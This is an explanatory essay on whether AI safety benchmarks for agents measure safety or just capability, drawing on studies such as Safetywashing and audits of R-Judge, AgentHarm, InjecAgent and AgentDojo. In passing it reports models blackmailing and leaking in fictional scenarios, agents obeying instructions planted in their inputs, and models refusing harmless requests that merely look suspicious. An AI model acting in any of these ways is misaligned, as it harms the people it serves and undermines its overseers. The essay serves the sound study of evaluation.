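Validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a test's score, not to the test itself. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle, which comes from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, to four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that act by using tools such as email. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks and measures how much of each one it completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant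 instructions in the material an agent reads and test whether the agent follows them.

R-Judge may help a hospital that wants one system to check the work of others. It is much weaker evidence about how a system will act, because a system that recognises a forged prescription may still forge one when a user asks. Wang and colleagues examine the use of a single safety score to choose a model for an agent.

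### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often compare tests by rank correlation. Spearman's version, written ρ, is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. It is near 0 if a model's place in one ranking says little about its place in the other. When no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The hospital's systems rank A, B2, B, C for helpfulness and C, B2, B, A for safety. A and C each move three places and the others stay put, so Σ*d*² is 18 and ρ is −0.8. With only four systems, two unrelated tests would give −0.8 or lower one time in six, so even a correlation this strong is weak evidence of a trade-off.

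Scores on two tests can also be correlated because both depend on a third factor. Children with bigger feet read better, but only because they tend to be older. A partial correlation removes the influence of such a factor. To remove capability from a comparison of two safety tests, we predict each model's rank on both tests from its capability rank. We then check whether the models that did better than predicted on one test also did better than predicted on the other. This removes only the capability we have measured, so if we measured it with exam questions, differences in skill with tools may still affect the result.

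### Which safety tests follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was an early large comparison of capability and safety scores, covering 26 chat models that are now old. The researchers converted scores from twelve capability benchmarks to a common scale and found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. The researchers then reversed safety scores where necessary, so that higher always meant safer, and calculated each one's rank correlation with capability.

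For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The safety benchmarks varied enormously:

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
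| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that could help build weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The tests with the highest correlations mostly measure a model's knowledge or the quality of its answers. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what matters morally in a situation, which a skilled fraudster could do as well as an honest person. The sycophancy test, by contrast, measures what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between ethical knowledge and propensity, but warn that such intuitions are a poor substitute for measuring the correlation.

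"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of AI safety benchmarks often capture general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores on these tests, and call the result progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". This is a fair objection to the company's claim, but the tests can still be relevant to safety. A model that stops repeating medical myths because it has learned more medicine is less likely to mislead a patient. A hospital comparing models only has to avoid crediting the same knowledge twice, once as capability and once as safety.

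A model scores well on WMDP by answering questions about biology, chemistry and computer security incorrectly. The large negative correlations between WMDP and capability scores therefore mainly show that models with more general knowledge also have more dangerous knowledge, not that they are more willing to help someone cause harm. Adding a WMDP score to a capability score would count knowledge twice with opposite signs, so the two counts would partly cancel out.

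A newer study with more models also has mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks whose results were unreliable or nearly uniform. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same type. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. They found similar patterns when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

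The clearest conflict in their data is that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that merely look suspicious. This matters more to the hospital than a correlation with exam results, because a needless refusal directly lowers the helpfulness score. A system may be able to answer a nurse's question about an overdose and still refuse. Whether safety conflicts with capability therefore depends partly on whether the capability score measures what a system can answer or what it actually answers.

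### When the marking changes the answer

One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. This is a serious problem for buyers, because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new commercial model.

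A test's format can affect its scores as much as its subject does. When the same researchers compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, tests with the same format agreed more than tests of the same concept. Tests marked by another language model formed a particularly distinct group. Some of the apparent agreement between two safety tests may therefore come from a shared marking method.

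R-Judge shows how much a marking rule can hide. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *p*, the share of all records that are unsafe, and its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so *p* is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690.

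A program that flags every prescription as unsafe outscores five of the 21 models that gave valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the harmless records but scored only 0.702 because it missed almost half of the unsafe ones. A hospital that used the program would get an alarm about every prescription, and its staff would soon ignore the alarms.

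Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of harmless records it clears. The program scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. But the choice of scoring rule also affects how closely safety appears to be related to capability. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, while the share of harmless records cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. Both measures came from the same verdicts, so a researcher could report that R-Judge scores rise with knowledge or that they hardly do, depending on which measure she chose.

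### A trade-off that disappeared

Wang and colleagues audited up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, running each benchmark with its official code and scorer. Across 18 models, they found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how many harmless records a model cleared on R-Judge and how safe it was on AgentHarm. In an early group of seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which they first read as a trade-off.

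Of the groups of seven drawn at random from the 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so a small panel can easily show a trade-off by chance. The correlation for all 18 models isn't firm either, since leaving out one developer's models could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

AgentHarm also mixes safety with competence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The highest AgentHarm safety score in the group, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 30 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It may have refused most of the tasks or just been bad at them. Incompetence alone can't explain the high score, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 for safety.

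To look at capability directly, the researchers averaged each model's MMLU and GPQA results and compared this knowledge score with the model's scores on three other tests. They later added newer models for two of the tests. The table gives the correlations, with the number of models in brackets.

| Outside test | Models from 2024–25 | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20) | Not repeated |
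| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Staying safe under three jailbreak methods | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Models that knew more were better at the customer-service tasks but tended to behave worse in the fictional scenarios. The second correlation could be zero, since its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09, and from −0.54 to +0.22 with 40 models. The difference between the first two rows is better supported. On the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. At least for these models, behaviour in the scenarios wasn't just another measure of knowledge.

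The models o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in about 99, 70 and 19 per cent of their decisions respectively. A buyer couldn't have predicted from the knowledge scores alone which model would behave worst.

The researchers also tested whether the safety benchmarks predicted customer-service success after adjusting for knowledge. They found no clear relation for R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm, and the largest partial correlation was −0.23. AgentDojo had results for only five models. A panel of this size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so these results don't show that safety and task success are independent.

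### Whether safety tests agree with one another

Safety scores may also differ from one another in what they measure. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. They measured overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if there is no overall agreement. *W* was 0.10, no better than chance.

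Some models rank very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with an unsafe score of 0.04, but on AgentDojo the planted instructions succeeded every time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on AgentHarm, at 0.74, and the safest on AgentDojo, at 0.40. Li and colleagues think that the models with the worst AgentDojo results are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including an attacker's. If so, the ability to follow instructions makes an assistant both useful and vulnerable to attack.

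The figure of 0.10 probably overstates the disagreement slightly. Ten of the eleven models with results on all four benchmarks tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them. However, the reversals between AgentHarm and AgentDojo don't depend on InjecAgent.

Tests that target the same behaviour can agree much more closely. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test and found a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is good evidence of convergent validity for that one behaviour. The correlation's interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and two models are missing because they had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored as very safe on AgentHarm, the interval would have included zero.

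Tests with the same label don't always agree. Desai and colleagues found that tests of refusal often agreed weakly with one another, as did tests of bias and tests of whether models can detect unsafe content. They don't take this as proof that the tests are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

The "safety" score in the hospital's table may therefore already be a sum of unrelated scores, with weights that nobody discussed. A system that resists planted instructions and one that refuses to help poisoners could both score 0.80. The committee should decide which of these failures it fears, then check whether scores on the test for that failure correlate with capability.

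### What would settle the question

Larger panels would help. By a standard calculation, a researcher needs about 85 independent models for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. In practice she would need more, because models from one developer share data and training methods. She should also run each test several times and fix her analysis in advance. Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark once per model and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call their work exploratory. Their caution is unusual, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

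Even a very large panel couldn't show that making a model safer makes it less capable. Developers differ in many ways, and one that neglects safety may also happen to build strong models. A better experiment would train the same model with and without a particular kind of safety training and give both versions the same tests. If the safety-trained version were less capable, that would show a trade-off for that method, though another method might avoid it. OpenAI's controlled pair came close to this experiment, but both models had some kind of safety training.

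Experiments like this need tests that record both capability and safety. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 report only safety, so a model could score better on them by becoming less capable. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of models that are equally useful at harmless tasks.

The most important missing evidence is about what happens after release. The same review found that nobody had checked the benchmarks' results against records of real incidents. Most benchmarks also don't measure how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Of all 210, 81 per cent tested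 only for risks already identified.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate for each type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates look similar for test requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1 per cent), but requests involving hate or toxicity were nearly three times as common in the conversations they used. In 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would therefore be expected to fail about once on self-harm and seven times on hate or toxicity.

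Even if the two scores are uncorrelated, capability affects how severe a failure can be. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 couldn't.

A group of hospitals could test its safety score by recording every dangerous answer that reached a member of staff. After a year, it could check whether systems with better safety scores had produced fewer of these answers than equally capable systems with worse scores. If they hadn't, the hospitals would have learned nothing useful from the safety score that they couldn't have learned from the capability score, even if the safety questions looked sensible.
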